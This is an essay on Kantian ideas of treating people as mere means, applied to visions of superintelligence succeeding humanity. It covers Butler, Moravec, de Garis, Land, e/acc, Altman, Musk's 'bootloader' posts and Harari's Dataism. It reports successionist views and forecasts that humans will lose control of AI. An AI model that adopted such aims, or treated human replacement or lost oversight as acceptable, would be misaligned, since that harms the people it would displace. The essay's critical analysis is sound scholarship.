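# People as means in visions of posthuman and superintelligent futures

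## What does it mean to treat people as means?

Some technologists and philosophers describe humanity as a stage on the way to something greater. In one version, people build a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In another, they give way to posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far beyond human ones. Critics often object that these visions treat human beings as mere means to an end. The phrase comes from the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), and it needs careful interpretation because people constantly treat one another as means, usually without doing anything wrong.

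### Kant's formula of humanity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant stated what he took to be the supreme principle of morality in several ways. One of them, the formula of humanity, tells each person to treat humanity, in himself and in everybody else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is important because the formula does not forbid all use of other people. In an everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, a diner uses the waiter to get dinner and the waiter uses the diner to get a tip, and neither has reason to complain. Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* revives an example of Kant's own, in which you use a mason to build a house while the mason uses you to earn money.

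As Kleingeld reads Kant, "humanity" in the formula means the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination, not membership in the human species. Human beings are the obvious example, but the definition could also apply to other beings.

Kant held that the ban on treating people merely as means is absolute. A surgeon would be wrong to take one unwilling person's organs, even to save five patients. He also thought that a person can act wrongly without breaking this ban. Someone who shows contempt for another person, or who refuses to help a stranger in need, may not be using them at all, but still fails to treat them as an end, as the first half of the formula requires.

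### What "merely" adds

Kant explained what it is to treat a person as a means with the example of a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender, Kant wrote, "cannot possibly agree" to the borrower's way of behaving toward him. Philosophers have drawn rival tests from that remark, and a variation on Kant's example of a mason shows how they differ. A client hires a builder to put up a wall and either pays the agreed price (the honest version) or never intends to pay (the dishonest version).

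Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard ask whether the builder *could* consent. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, quotes Korsgaard's conditions for possible consent: "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings". The honest client meets these conditions, since the builder knows the terms and can turn the job down. The dishonest client's builder can't consent to what she is doing, because he agrees to a paid job that she isn't offering. If he saw through her promise, he would have no paid job to accept.

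Korsgaard holds that the builder must be able to consent to the client's action, while O'Neill holds that he must be able to consent to her maxim, the principle on which she acts. Kleingeld objects to both versions. A radical altruist could consent to being killed by a surgeon for his organs, so Korsgaard's version implies that a surgeon who kills an unwilling victim for his organs does not use him merely as a means, which is hard to believe. O'Neill's version implies that a bystander whose maxim is never to help anyone uses a drowning man, because the man cannot agree to that maxim, even though the bystander is ignoring him. Parfit adds an example of a lie told for a good reason. If a woman learned that Grey was a murderer, she could not hide it from him, and he would kill her too. A friend who lies to her about Grey makes it impossible for her to consent to the lie, but she could hardly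 reproach him for it.

A simpler test is whether the person *does* consent. It gives the same results in the builder's two cases, provided that consent obtained by deceit does not count. Robert Nozick and Thomas Scanlon have both defended views of this kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples in both directions. An unconscious patient has not consented to the experimental treatment that is the only way to save him, yet the physician who gives it to him hardly uses him merely as a means. A mother who becomes a rich man's personal slave in return for her children's schooling has given informed consent, but many people would still say that he is just using her.

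Kleingeld addresses this problem by requiring the user to make the use conditional on the other person's genuine consent, as a matter of moral principle. She imagines a dictator who selects members of a persecuted group for dangerous medical experiments. One of them, a convinced utilitarian, sincerely agrees for the sake of the medical benefits, and the dictator laughs at him because she would have gone ahead anyway. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses everyone except this one man merely as a means. A client who would have forced a builder to work also fails Kleingeld's test, even if the builder took the job gladly.

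Derek Parfit's test, sketched in his 2002 lectures and developed in chapter 9 of *On What Matters* (2011), is based on the user's attitude. Roughly, one person treats another merely as a means if he regards her as a tool and would do to her whatever best served his aims. What he would have done in other circumstances therefore matters. Parfit compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One would inflict any amount of pain to get better data, while the other accepts worse data to avoid causing any pain. Both use the animals, but only the first uses them merely as a means, even when her experiments happen to be painless. Parfit also describes the bandits who held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, and they let her choose which of two rings to give up. They may have acted wrongly, but they did not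 treat her merely as a means, because their principles limited what they would do to her.

The attitude test can reverse the verdicts on the builder's two clients. The honest client may think of him as she thinks of a cement mixer, and pay him only because a lawsuit would cost more. She then treats him merely as a means, but does nothing wrong in paying him. The same is true of the gangster in Parfit's lectures who pays for his coffee because robbing the seller is not worth the trouble. The dishonest client may have scruples that would stop her from cheating a builder whom the loss would ruin. If so, the test implies that she does not treat this builder merely as a means, although she has done exactly what Kant's false promiser did.

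So the test is lenient, as Parfit knew. According to a blog summary of his chapter, *Parfit, Derek* (2012), he showed how weak the ban could be with the example of a slave-owner who lets his slaves rest in the hottest part of the day. That one act of consideration seems enough to clear the owner of treating his slaves merely as means, even though he still owns them.

Parfit concluded that "merely as a means" is a standard for judging attitudes, and that acts should be judged by a different one. He proposed that harming people without their consent is wrong unless the harm is the only way to achieve some good aim and is not disproportionate to it. In his example, a woman called White stands on a trapdoor above a railway, and dropping her in front of a runaway train would stop it and save five people. He argued that White could rationally agree to die for the five, and that someone who would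 only ever treat people in ways to which they could rationally agree does not treat her merely as a means by dropping her, even if she refuses. The act may still be wrong, but for some other reason.

Nozick had held that harming a person without her consent for some further end is enough to treat her merely as a means. Parfit replied with the example of a man who can save his own life only by an act that makes a bystander, Blue, lose a finger. He could also escape paralysis if she lost a second finger, but he accepts paralysis to spare her that. Although he harms Blue to save himself, he does not regard her as a tool. Philosophy News' *Tendentious Terminology in Ethics* makes a related complaint on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. It argues that opponents can accuse them of treating people as mere means only by giving the phrase a new sense. The complaint is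 fair if the phrase is taken literally, since a consequentialist who counts the victim's welfare equally with everyone else's does not ignore her. But counting her welfare equally does not give her the veto that the consent tests were meant to secure.

None of these tests sorts every case correctly, but they identify two things we can deny a person when we use her: concern for her as someone with ends of her own, and a say in what happens to her. To treat someone merely as a means is to use her while denying her either of these. A book that predicts humanity's replacement harms nobody by existing, so we should ask Parfit's question about the attitude it expresses. A project that tries to bring about that replacement also raises the question of consent.

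### Value and moral status

A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Parfit distinguished aims in a similar way. According to Adams (1989), he held that a person seeks an ultimate aim for its own sake and an instrumental aim for the sake of something else. A bus ticket has only instrumental value. A builder has both kinds, which Kant's phrase "at the same time" allows for, so calling him useful does not diminish him unless the claim is that he is *only* useful.

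How people value others is also separate from how they treat them. A client can sincerely believe that her builder matters for his own sake and still cheat him.

A being has moral status if its interests or rights count morally for its own sake. Breaking a builder's trowel may wrong the builder but not the trowel, which has no moral status. Some philosophers think moral status works like the right to vote, where a professor of constitutional law has one vote, the same as an eighteen-year-old. On this view, any being that crosses a threshold has full moral status, the equal and highest standing usually ascribed to all persons. Others think moral status comes in degrees and rises with whatever capacities ground it, such as reason or the ability to suffer. Many people combine the two views, holding that moral status varies among animals but is equal among persons.

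The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant's readers and other theorists must decide whether the rule against treating people merely as means also protects human embryos, people in a persistent vegetative state, chimpanzees and dolphins. The same question arises for minds far more capable than ours. If moral status comes in degrees without an upper limit, their claims could outweigh human claims simply because of the kind of beings they are. If it depends on a single threshold, they would have the same status as any human who meets it.

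### Four things that "a means" can mean

"Humanity is a means to superintelligence" can express at least four claims, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a bishop brings forty masons to a hill, and thirty years later a cathedral stands there.

The weakest claim is the causal one that the masons' work brought the cathedral into existence. This is a historical fact, equally true of the oxen and the quarry, and it implies nothing about what anyone may do to a mason. To justify sacrificing the masons, one would have to add that anyone who helps produce something great may be sacrificed for it, and nobody believes this of midwives or schoolteachers.

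The next claim is about purpose, that the masons were there *for* the cathedral. That was the bishop's purpose in hiring them, but the masons may have come for the wages, for the glory of God, or to get away from home. The claim is stronger if the bishop founds a village on the hill and encourages its families to have sons, so that there will always be people to cut stone. Those sons owe their existence to his plan. But if one of them would rather keep bees, the bishop still has no right to force him to cut stone, unless a maker's purpose binds those he makes and overrides their refusal. The purpose claim needs that premise, which is contested. Applied to the whole of humanity, it also needs someone or something that had the purpose, perhaps a god or a history that aims at a goal.

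According to the third claim, the masons' *worth* lies in the cathedral. Many masons would have accepted a mild form of this claim, since people often think that a great work is part of what makes their lives worthwhile. The strong form denies the masons any final value, and with it their dignity, a worth that cannot be traded against other goods. This comes closest to permitting their sacrifice, because it removes the most obvious reason for leaving a mason in peace. But a claim about what is valuable does not by itself establish what is permissible. A bishop who thought the masons worthless in themselves could still believe that he was bound by his contract or by the commandment against killing. To conclude that he may sacrifice them, he would also have to believe that value alone settles what he may do, or that a being without final value has no claims on anybody.

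The last claim is that the bishop has licence to work the masons to death, or to wall one of them up in the foundations for luck, if the cathedral requires it. Kant's formula directly forbids this. The formula is compatible with the causal claim, and it conflicts with claims about purpose or worth only where they deny that people are ends in themselves.

Someone can also arrive at the licence without the other three. A bishop might grant that every mason has final value and full moral status, but still think the cathedral is worth more than forty of their lives. Parfit imagines that a nuclear power station is about to explode and kill a million people, and that the only way to prevent this is to kill one innocent woman, Green. He thought most people would permit the killing. They do not suppose that Green exists for the sake of the million or that her worth lies in saving them. Refuting every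 claim about humanity's cosmic purpose therefore does not answer someone who argues from the size of the stakes.

### Using, removing and discarding people

An agent can sacrifice people for an aim without using them. The American philosopher Warren Quinn explained why this might matter when he revised the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that the same harm is harder to justify as a means to a good end than as a side effect. In the standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to terrify their government into surrender, and another bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die.

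McMahan (1994) explains a weakness in the doctrine in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Strictly speaking, the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *look* dead until the surrender, so he could deny that he intends their deaths. Quinn answered by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further his purpose through their involvement. The terror bomber does, because he intends his bombs to hit the civilians, even if he denies intending their deaths.

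Quinn then divided deliberate harm further. *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan, 2018) quotes him as saying that some of it "benefits from the presence of the victim", while some "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". A quick test is to imagine that the victims had never been there. The plan of someone who uses people would then fail, while the plan of someone who removes them would go more smoothly. On the cathedral hill, the bishop uses a mason whom he works to death, while a family whose cottage stands where the nave should go is in his way. Villagers downstream who fall ill because the quarry fouls their water are neither used nor in his way, since he intends nothing for them.

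Deliberate harm of either kind is harder to justify than a side effect. Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that this is because deliberate harm also involves an offensive presumption that "the victim is available for one's purposes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, deliberate harm may still be permissible under his rule, but it needs a larger offsetting benefit than a side effect would. Quinn also suggested that fatal use may be harder to justify than fatal removal.

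Critics have attacked both the rationale and the ranking. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that people can do permissible things for the same objectionable reasons, as in the example of the gangster's coffee, so those reasons cannot be what makes an act wrong. McMahan accepts that use may be worse than removal when all else is equal, but denies that removal is therefore easy to justify. In his example, a man flees from a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge on which an innocent hiker is standing. If he shakes the bridge to make her fall, he does not use her, since he would prefer that she were somewhere else. Most people would still say that he may not kill her to save himself. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015), a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Quong, reaches the compatible conclusion that the distinction between using and eliminating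 is not enough to explain why anyone may kill an innocent person who poses a threat.

People can also be harmed after they stop being useful. Once the cathedral is finished, the bishop no longer needs the masons. If they have savings and another site to go to, he can let them go without wronging anyone. But he may wrong them if they have grown old on the hill, live in his houses and eat from his stores, and he turns them out in winter. They are now of little use to him and need not be in his way, but he is withdrawing support that he gave only while it benefited him. The masons' consent to build the cathedral made it acceptable to use them for that work, but it did not cover being abandoned afterwards and so cannot excuse it.

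Discarding people can overlap with the other two kinds of harm, treating them as obstacles and using them. If the bishop wants the old men's houses for his canons, the men have become obstacles. If he leaves them to die because he has a use for their deaths, he is using them again. McMahan describes a passer-by who is ready to give first aid to an accident victim until she notices his donor card and remembers two friends who need transplants. She goes to call an ambulance instead, knowing it will come too late to save him. She lets him die for his organs without ever touching him.

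Much of what critics of posthuman futures call instrumental treatment is removal or discarding. A machine that wanted the land and energy people depend on would have no use for the people and would be better off without them. If humanity builds its successor and then makes way, people are used during the building and may be removed or discarded afterward. A defender of such a future can truthfully answer that nobody will be using human beings once the new minds exist. This answers the charge that people are treated merely as means from that point on, but it doesn't address the first half of Kant's formula or whatever rights people have not to be killed, dispossessed or abandoned. It may not even settle the charge about the earlier period, if Parfit is right that how one person treats another depends partly on what he would have done in different circumstances. The bishop could have paid fair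 wages on the hill for thirty years whether or not he regarded the masons merely as means, and what he does with the old masons in winter is evidence of which attitude he had.

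## Who has described humanity as a stage in building its successor?

The idea is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, described it in a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, "Darwin among the Machines", appeared on 13 June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". It applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years old, to watches and steam engines. Butler argued that machines were developing faster than any animal ever had and that people were breeding them, so "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

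Butler expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and he did not think this would be so bad. He reasoned that people look after their horses because they need them, and machines would likewise need people to fuel them, repair them and help them reproduce. He was confident that people would always do this last job. In the closing lines, however, he called for "war to the death" against the machines and the destruction of every one.

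Butler's letter is partly a joke, and it is hard to know how much of it he meant. If it is taken literally, he claims that humans bring their successor into existence and predicts that people will afterwards live like well-kept livestock. He doesn't suggest that building a successor is humanity's purpose, or that people's worth depends on it.

He returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country whose people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them. Its author considers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by themselves, and answers that red clover can't either. Clover needs the humble-bee to reproduce, yet nobody says that it has no reproductive system, because the bee is part of it. People may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. The example also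 shows, perhaps by accident, how much the causal claim differs from the claim about purpose. The bee helps the clover reproduce but doesn't exist for that purpose. It comes for nectar, much as the masons on the cathedral hill may have come for their wages.

A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs, a view Butler himself had put forward in *The Press* in 1865. Later readers mostly remembered the first writer. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage, citing *Erewhon* as the model.

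### Moravec and de Garis

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the same future with affection. In *Mind Children* (1988) he forecast a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have replaced it. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time, but sooner or later the machines would seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Moravec thought very little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about humanity.

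Moravec could say this because he believed that a person is a pattern that can move from one body to another. In his best-known thought experiment, a robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain one layer at a time, simulates each layer on a computer and removes the tissue it has copied. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on the machine. The patient has survived if Moravec is right about what a person is; otherwise, the surgeon has slowly killed a volunteer. The thought experiment also offers no alternative for people who want neither to be copied nor to fade away.

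*Mind Children* is mainly a prediction, but Moravec's later book, *Robot* (1999), also advises humanity to give its mind children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". This goes beyond the causal claim that humanity will produce its successor, because it makes humanity's reason for staying depend on what it still contributes. That comes close to saying that the worth of the species lies in its successor. The advice still falls well short of permitting anyone to be sacrificed, and Moravec expected people to enjoy a comfortable retirement first.

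Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains, expected a much bloodier transition. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he uses "artilect" to mean an artificial intellect with trillions of times human capacity. He predicts that humanity will split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them. The Terrans have a reason to strike early because they will have no chance once artilects exist. De Garis therefore expects a war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, that kills billions before any artilect has harmed anyone.

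De Garis's Cosmists hold the purpose claim as something close to a religion. They believe that building godlike minds, or artilects, is humanity's destiny and that failing to build them would be a cosmic tragedy. They know that artilects might treat people as people treat insects, and they accept that risk. De Garis described himself as torn between the camps but leaned toward the Cosmists. Of these writers, he comes closest to the fourth claim, that people may be sacrificed. The Cosmists do not want anyone to die, but they want artilects enough to risk the lives of people who have refused to take that risk.

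### Land and the effective accelerationists

The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, wrote about the end of humanity without parental feeling for its successor. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in "Meltdown" (1994). In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity.

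Land casts the future machine itself as the planner, reaching back in time to organise human commerce for its own construction. Taken literally, this is backwards causation, but his essays mix philosophy with science fiction so thoroughly that it may be a mistake to take it literally. A more sober version is that markets reward whatever makes production cleverer, whether or not it helps the people involved, and may eventually produce machines that do not need people at all. That version is only a claim about what trade may cause. Land's own attitude goes further, since he plainly gives human survival little or no weight. He doesn't argue that anyone may kill for the machine, partly because he thinks hardly anyone is in a position to decide anything.

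Effective accelerationism ("e/acc") is a loose movement of technologists who want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible. It took its name partly from the tradition Land belongs to, and its mood from start-up culture. In "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), two pseudonymous founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos"), wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They contrasted this with transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings.

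"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life on behalf of effective accelerationism. This denies that being made of flesh gives anyone a special claim, but it leaves other reasons for protecting human beings, such as the fact that they can suffer and have plans. The notes also speak of following the "will of the universe", by which the founders mean a thermodynamic tendency toward civilisations that capture more energy. Verdon's part of the movement adds that intelligence must move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. This again assigns humanity a purpose, now derived from physics. But a tendency is not a will. Just as water's tendency to run downhill gives nobody a reason to flood a valley, a thermodynamic tendency gives nobody a reason to advance it.

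In 2017 Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others, published a blog post called "The Merge". He wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. We could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree, or work out how to merge with the machines successfully. The merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or only a close friendship with a chatbot. Altman treated the role of bootloader as the outcome to avoid, and thought a merge was probably our best case because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Musk had already used the bootloader phrase in 2014.

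### What a bootloader does

A computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off, so each time it starts, it has to copy the operating system, the large program that runs all the others, back into memory. The processor first runs a little code stored permanently on a chip, which checks the hardware and starts the bootloader. The bootloader finds the core of the operating system on the disk, copies it into memory and makes the processor jump to its first instruction. The operating system then runs the machine and can reuse the memory that the bootloader occupied. Ginevra Davis points out in *The Silicon Man* (Arena, March 2026) that nothing necessarily deletes the bootloader once its work is done.

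A bootloader has a purpose, because engineers write it for one job. It has only instrumental value, and it has no moral status, so overwriting it does not wrong it. A speaker who calls humanity a bootloader may mean only that people come first and machines take over afterwards, but the analogy also implies these three claims about humanity.

The bootloader analogy is also slightly wrong about humans' causal role. A bootloader loads an operating system that somebody else has already written, whereas people would have to write the superintelligence as well as start it. The analogy therefore understates what humans would contribute, which is a separate question from what they are worth.

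Davis openly defends the purpose claim. She argues that a thing can have a purpose without a designer, as a finch's curved beak has the purpose of cracking nuts. If building superintelligence turns out to be the most consequential thing humans ever do, that could be humanity's purpose in the same sense. But the beak has its purpose because finches with nut-cracking beaks left more offspring, which is why the beaks exist now. Nobody's ancestors left more children by building superintelligence, so calling it humanity's purpose would only mean that it is the largest effect humans happen to have, which is the causal claim again.

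Davis also recognizes that a purpose may be worth nothing to those who have it. She cites a thought experiment of Robert Nozick's in which humans discover that aliens bred them for food. They would then know why they exist, but they would not feel that life had gained a meaning. She believes creating superintelligence is a better purpose than feeding aliens because superintelligence would be grand, would grow out of everything people have written, and might find whatever meaning the universe has. These are reasons for people to *adopt* the project, but they don't show that it was theirs all along or that those who decline it have missed the point of being human.

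### Musk's posts from 2014 to 2026

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". The Spanish blogger Alvy (2015) posted a translation in *Superinteligencias futuras* the following February. The word "just" has the same role here as "merely" in Kant's formula. Musk's hope allows for people to play a part in creating superintelligence, as long as that is not all there is to them.

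Elon Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018 that "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively", in a conversation excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*. The best case, he said, was that people would merge with AI, which for some years was his remedy, as it was Altman's. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that people must merge with AI to overcome an "existential threat", and that it was "insane" how little attention anyone was paying. He has also often said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for siding with humans.

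On 2 April 2025, Musk recalled his old post and wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", dropping the earlier "hope", "just" and "unfortunately". Davis reads this as a sign that he had given up after a decade of trying, though she also finds some awe in it. Giving up fits with what he said that July, when Hetzner (2025) reported that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he wanted to be there to see it.

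On 5 October 2026 another user reminded people that Musk was already calling it "SI", for superintelligence, in 2014. Musk replied that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition" for a biological bootloader. A success condition is the test for whether a task has achieved its aim. Musk had feared this role for humanity in 2014 and observed it in 2025, but he now described it as something at which humanity could succeed.

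### How critics read the 2026 post

Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduced Musk's post, which had 5.6 million views at the time, and several replies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had revealed his true views and "thinks humanity is nothing more than" a biological tool. A few days later Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, asked Musk's allies whether they agreed with him. Ball described Musk as having claimed that "we are building a successor species" for which humanity had been the bootloader "all this time".

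Mother Jones offered what it called a rough translation: humanity would fulfil its cosmic purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all on its way to colonizing the universe". The magazine asked xAI, Musk's AI company, whether its policy was successionism, the view that AI may or should replace humanity. xAI did not immediately reply.

Ball's reading differs from Marcus's, though Torres, who has argued for years that many in Silicon Valley favour human extinction, treats them as the same. Marcus hears a willingness to act, which is closest to the licence claim. Miller hears a denial that people have any worth of their own. Ball attributes to Musk only the causal claim and, with "all this time", a hint of purpose. Mother Jones combines purpose with trampling. Four readers thus found at least three different claims in one fifteen-word sentence, which is some evidence that their readings came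 from the analogy.

The critics also had their own reasons to listen for it. Ball works for a competitor that Musk has sued. In a lecture at Harvard the same month, he defended continued human primacy, which he called "human chauvinism", against what he sees as an unspoken consensus in the industry. That doesn't make his reading wrong, but his question also served an argument he was making.

### A milder reading, and the evidence for it

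In the post, Musk names an achievement and credits it to humanity. He does not say that humans should die or that anyone may sacrifice them. A parent might likewise call seeing her children settled abroad a great success without meaning that her own life should then end. He also wrote "a" success condition, which leaves room for others. The setting was light, a reply to a fan about who had used a term first. On this reading, he meant that if we are going to be the bootloader anyway, we can at least do it well. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported the post in roughly this way, as Musk recasting his old warning while still worrying about safety.

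Some of Musk's other statements support this. AiF's *Тайное общество. Маск рассказал о сторонниках исчезновения человечества*, a Russian report on an interview clip, describes him attacking an "extinctionist mindset" and saying that a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without. In an earlier remark quoted by Gizmodo, he predicted that an AI that thinks far enough ahead "will care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars". He also gave it a quantity to maximise, "neurotransmitter tonnage", which biological brains have and silicon chips do not.

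Yet the comparison with that remark also supports the critics. Humanity goes to the stars in the earlier version, but superintelligence goes in the one from October 2026. The success condition does not mention people, so a universe full of machines in which the last human died long ago would satisfy it. Human survival is a surprising thing to leave out of a definition of humanity's success, though leaving it out does not amount to approving of human extinction.

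The fullest evidence of what Musk means is his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-host John Collison. "Propagating super intelligence to the stars" is partly an engineering and business plan for Musk, who heads a rocket company. He told Patel that within 36 months space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI", because solar panels produce about five times as much power there and need no batteries for the night. He also talked about building AI satellites on the moon and sending them into deep space.

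*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes Musk as saying "I don't think humans will be in control" of anything vastly more intelligent than they are. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, Musk said, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control over that". He said people could make sure that it had the right values, then corrected himself to "try to". In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Musk also said that most future intelligence and consciousness would be artificial, and that this was good as long as there was intelligence. Mowshowitz concluded that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive".

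That conclusion is a little too strong. Liron Shapira, who is at least as alarmed, reports in *Elon Musk's Insane Plan for Surviving AI Takeover* that Musk claimed in the same interview to have a plan for AI that would naturally support human flourishing. Shapira thinks the plan is dangerously flimsy, and he may be right, but Musk is not indifferent to people if he wants his AI to look after them. The interview shows that Musk cares about intelligence and consciousness wherever they occur, and that he no longer regards human control as a condition of a good future. He had already expressed something of this view in 2023, when he called humans "the only tiny candle of consciousness in an abyss of darkness" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who values humans for their consciousness could accept other conscious beings taking their place.

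Musk repeated the forecast on 23 July 2026 in an interview with *The Economist*. *Elon Musk on AI* (Garcia, 2026) reports that he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans probably to have lost control within ten. A Turkish report, Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, adds that he compared our future position to that of chimpanzees among humans. He said that the risk of catastrophe was not zero, but that nobody should press a stop button even if one existed, because the likeliest result is extraordinary abundance for everyone. He was proposing to gamble on behalf of people who had not been consulted, but for their possible benefit, which differs from sacrificing them for the good of the machines.

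On the whole, the milder reading better fits what Musk has said. He holds the causal claim without much doubt, and in October 2026 he came close to the purpose claim by giving humanity a success condition that only its successor could fulfil. He has not denied that people have final value, and he has rejected their extinction when someone raised it directly. But Marcus is right to worry that the success Musk described could happen without us if machines that nobody controls turn out to have the wrong values, a possibility the post leaves open.

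### Same forecast, different attitudes

Everyone in this history makes the causal claim, and the forecast has hardly changed since 1863, but the writers' attitudes to it differ. Butler's letter and Musk's first post are warnings, at least on the surface. Altman warns and offers a way out. Land predicts without regret, Moravec moves from predicting to recommending a graceful exit, and the effective accelerationists want to speed up the process. Later advocates of succession, such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the writer Daniel Faggella, have argued for it at more length. None of these attitudes follows from the forecast. Butler and Moravec both foresaw machines that surpass their makers, but Butler wrote of smashing them and Moravec of giving them every advantage.

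Butler, Moravec, Altman and de Garis also disagree about what happens to people. In Butler's account, people remain useful to the machines and live as their livestock. In Moravec's, they retire or become software. In Altman's, they merge with the machines, and in de Garis's, they may die before the machines are built. Only de Garis writes much about the people who oppose building them.

Musk has held three of these attitudes in twelve years. The second, resignation, is the hardest to understand, because it makes sense for a person who can do nothing about what is coming. Musk owns an AI company, is building a chip factory in Texas for it, and has said that he would not press the stop button. Butler's Erewhonians had far less power than he has, and they chose to get rid of their machines.

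## When would serving advanced AI reduce people to mere means?

The work of building a superintelligence would end, but people could go on serving it for as long as it wanted them. Two popular authors have described what that might involve. Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, describes a creed in which people matter only as processors of data. Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and philosopher, argues that a superintelligence would keep people because they make such good servants. Butler imagined something similar in 1863, with people fuelling and repairing their machines, but Harari and Stock can point to existing companies.

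### Dataism

In *The Religion of Data*, an excerpt from his book *Homo Deus*, Harari describes a creed he calls Dataism. Dataists believe that the universe consists of flows of data and that a thing's value is "determined by its contribution to data processing". He traces the belief to two sciences. Since Darwin, biologists have come to see organisms as biochemical algorithms, and since Turing, computer scientists have learned to write electronic ones. If the same mathematical laws govern both kinds of algorithm, people and computers do the same kind of work, and one can ask which does it better.

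The Dataist then reasons that if an experience is valuable only for its function in processing data, it loses its value once a computer performs that function better. When cars replaced carriages, Harari writes, "we didn't upgrade the horses – we retired them", and perhaps it is time to do the same with *Homo sapiens*. "Retired" understates what happened, since the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

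Dataists hold both the purpose claim and the strong form of the worth claim. The abstract of Harari's talk *The Rise of Data Religion* describes humanity's "cosmic vocation" as creating an all-encompassing data-processing system and then merging into it. Dataists also want to connect everything to the system, "including heretics who don't want to be plugged in", according to a passage quoted in The American Scholar's *More Than Human*.

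But a reader can accept that organisms are algorithms and still reject everything Dataists say about value. Suppose that a toothache is an algorithm for detecting damaged teeth. A scanner may detect the damage sooner and more accurately, but the toothache still hurts just as much. Only someone who already believed that pain matters solely as a signal would conclude that it no longer matters.

Harari neither endorses nor rejects the creed. He said in an interview that Noema published, "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good", and *Homo Deus* offers its scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies". But when the interviewer suggested that creating something better than ourselves would destroy human autonomy and dignity, he called that an open question. A content analysis from WU Vienna found that he shared a reductive view of humans in 75% of his 118 claims on the subject, though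 his tone was mostly neutral. This would be consistent with the interview if he accepts much of the Dataists' biology without endorsing their ethics.

### Altman's energy comparison

A remark Sam Altman made in February 2026 sounded to many people like Dataism. An interviewer in New Delhi had asked him about the electricity that AI uses. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called the concern "fair" and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. But he added that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting twenty years of life and food as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who came before. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a person and a trained model use to answer the same question, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure.

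Altman's own figures make his claim about answers plausible. In June 2025 he estimated that a ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses that much energy in about a minute. The query estimate is older than GPT-5, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, and harder requests take more energy.

Counting twenty years of food as training is much harder to justify. A child needs food whether or not she ever answers a question, and her childhood is part of her life, not just preparation for it. Training a model doesn't save that food either, because people still need to eat. The comparison could guide a decision only if someone were choosing between raising people and training models.

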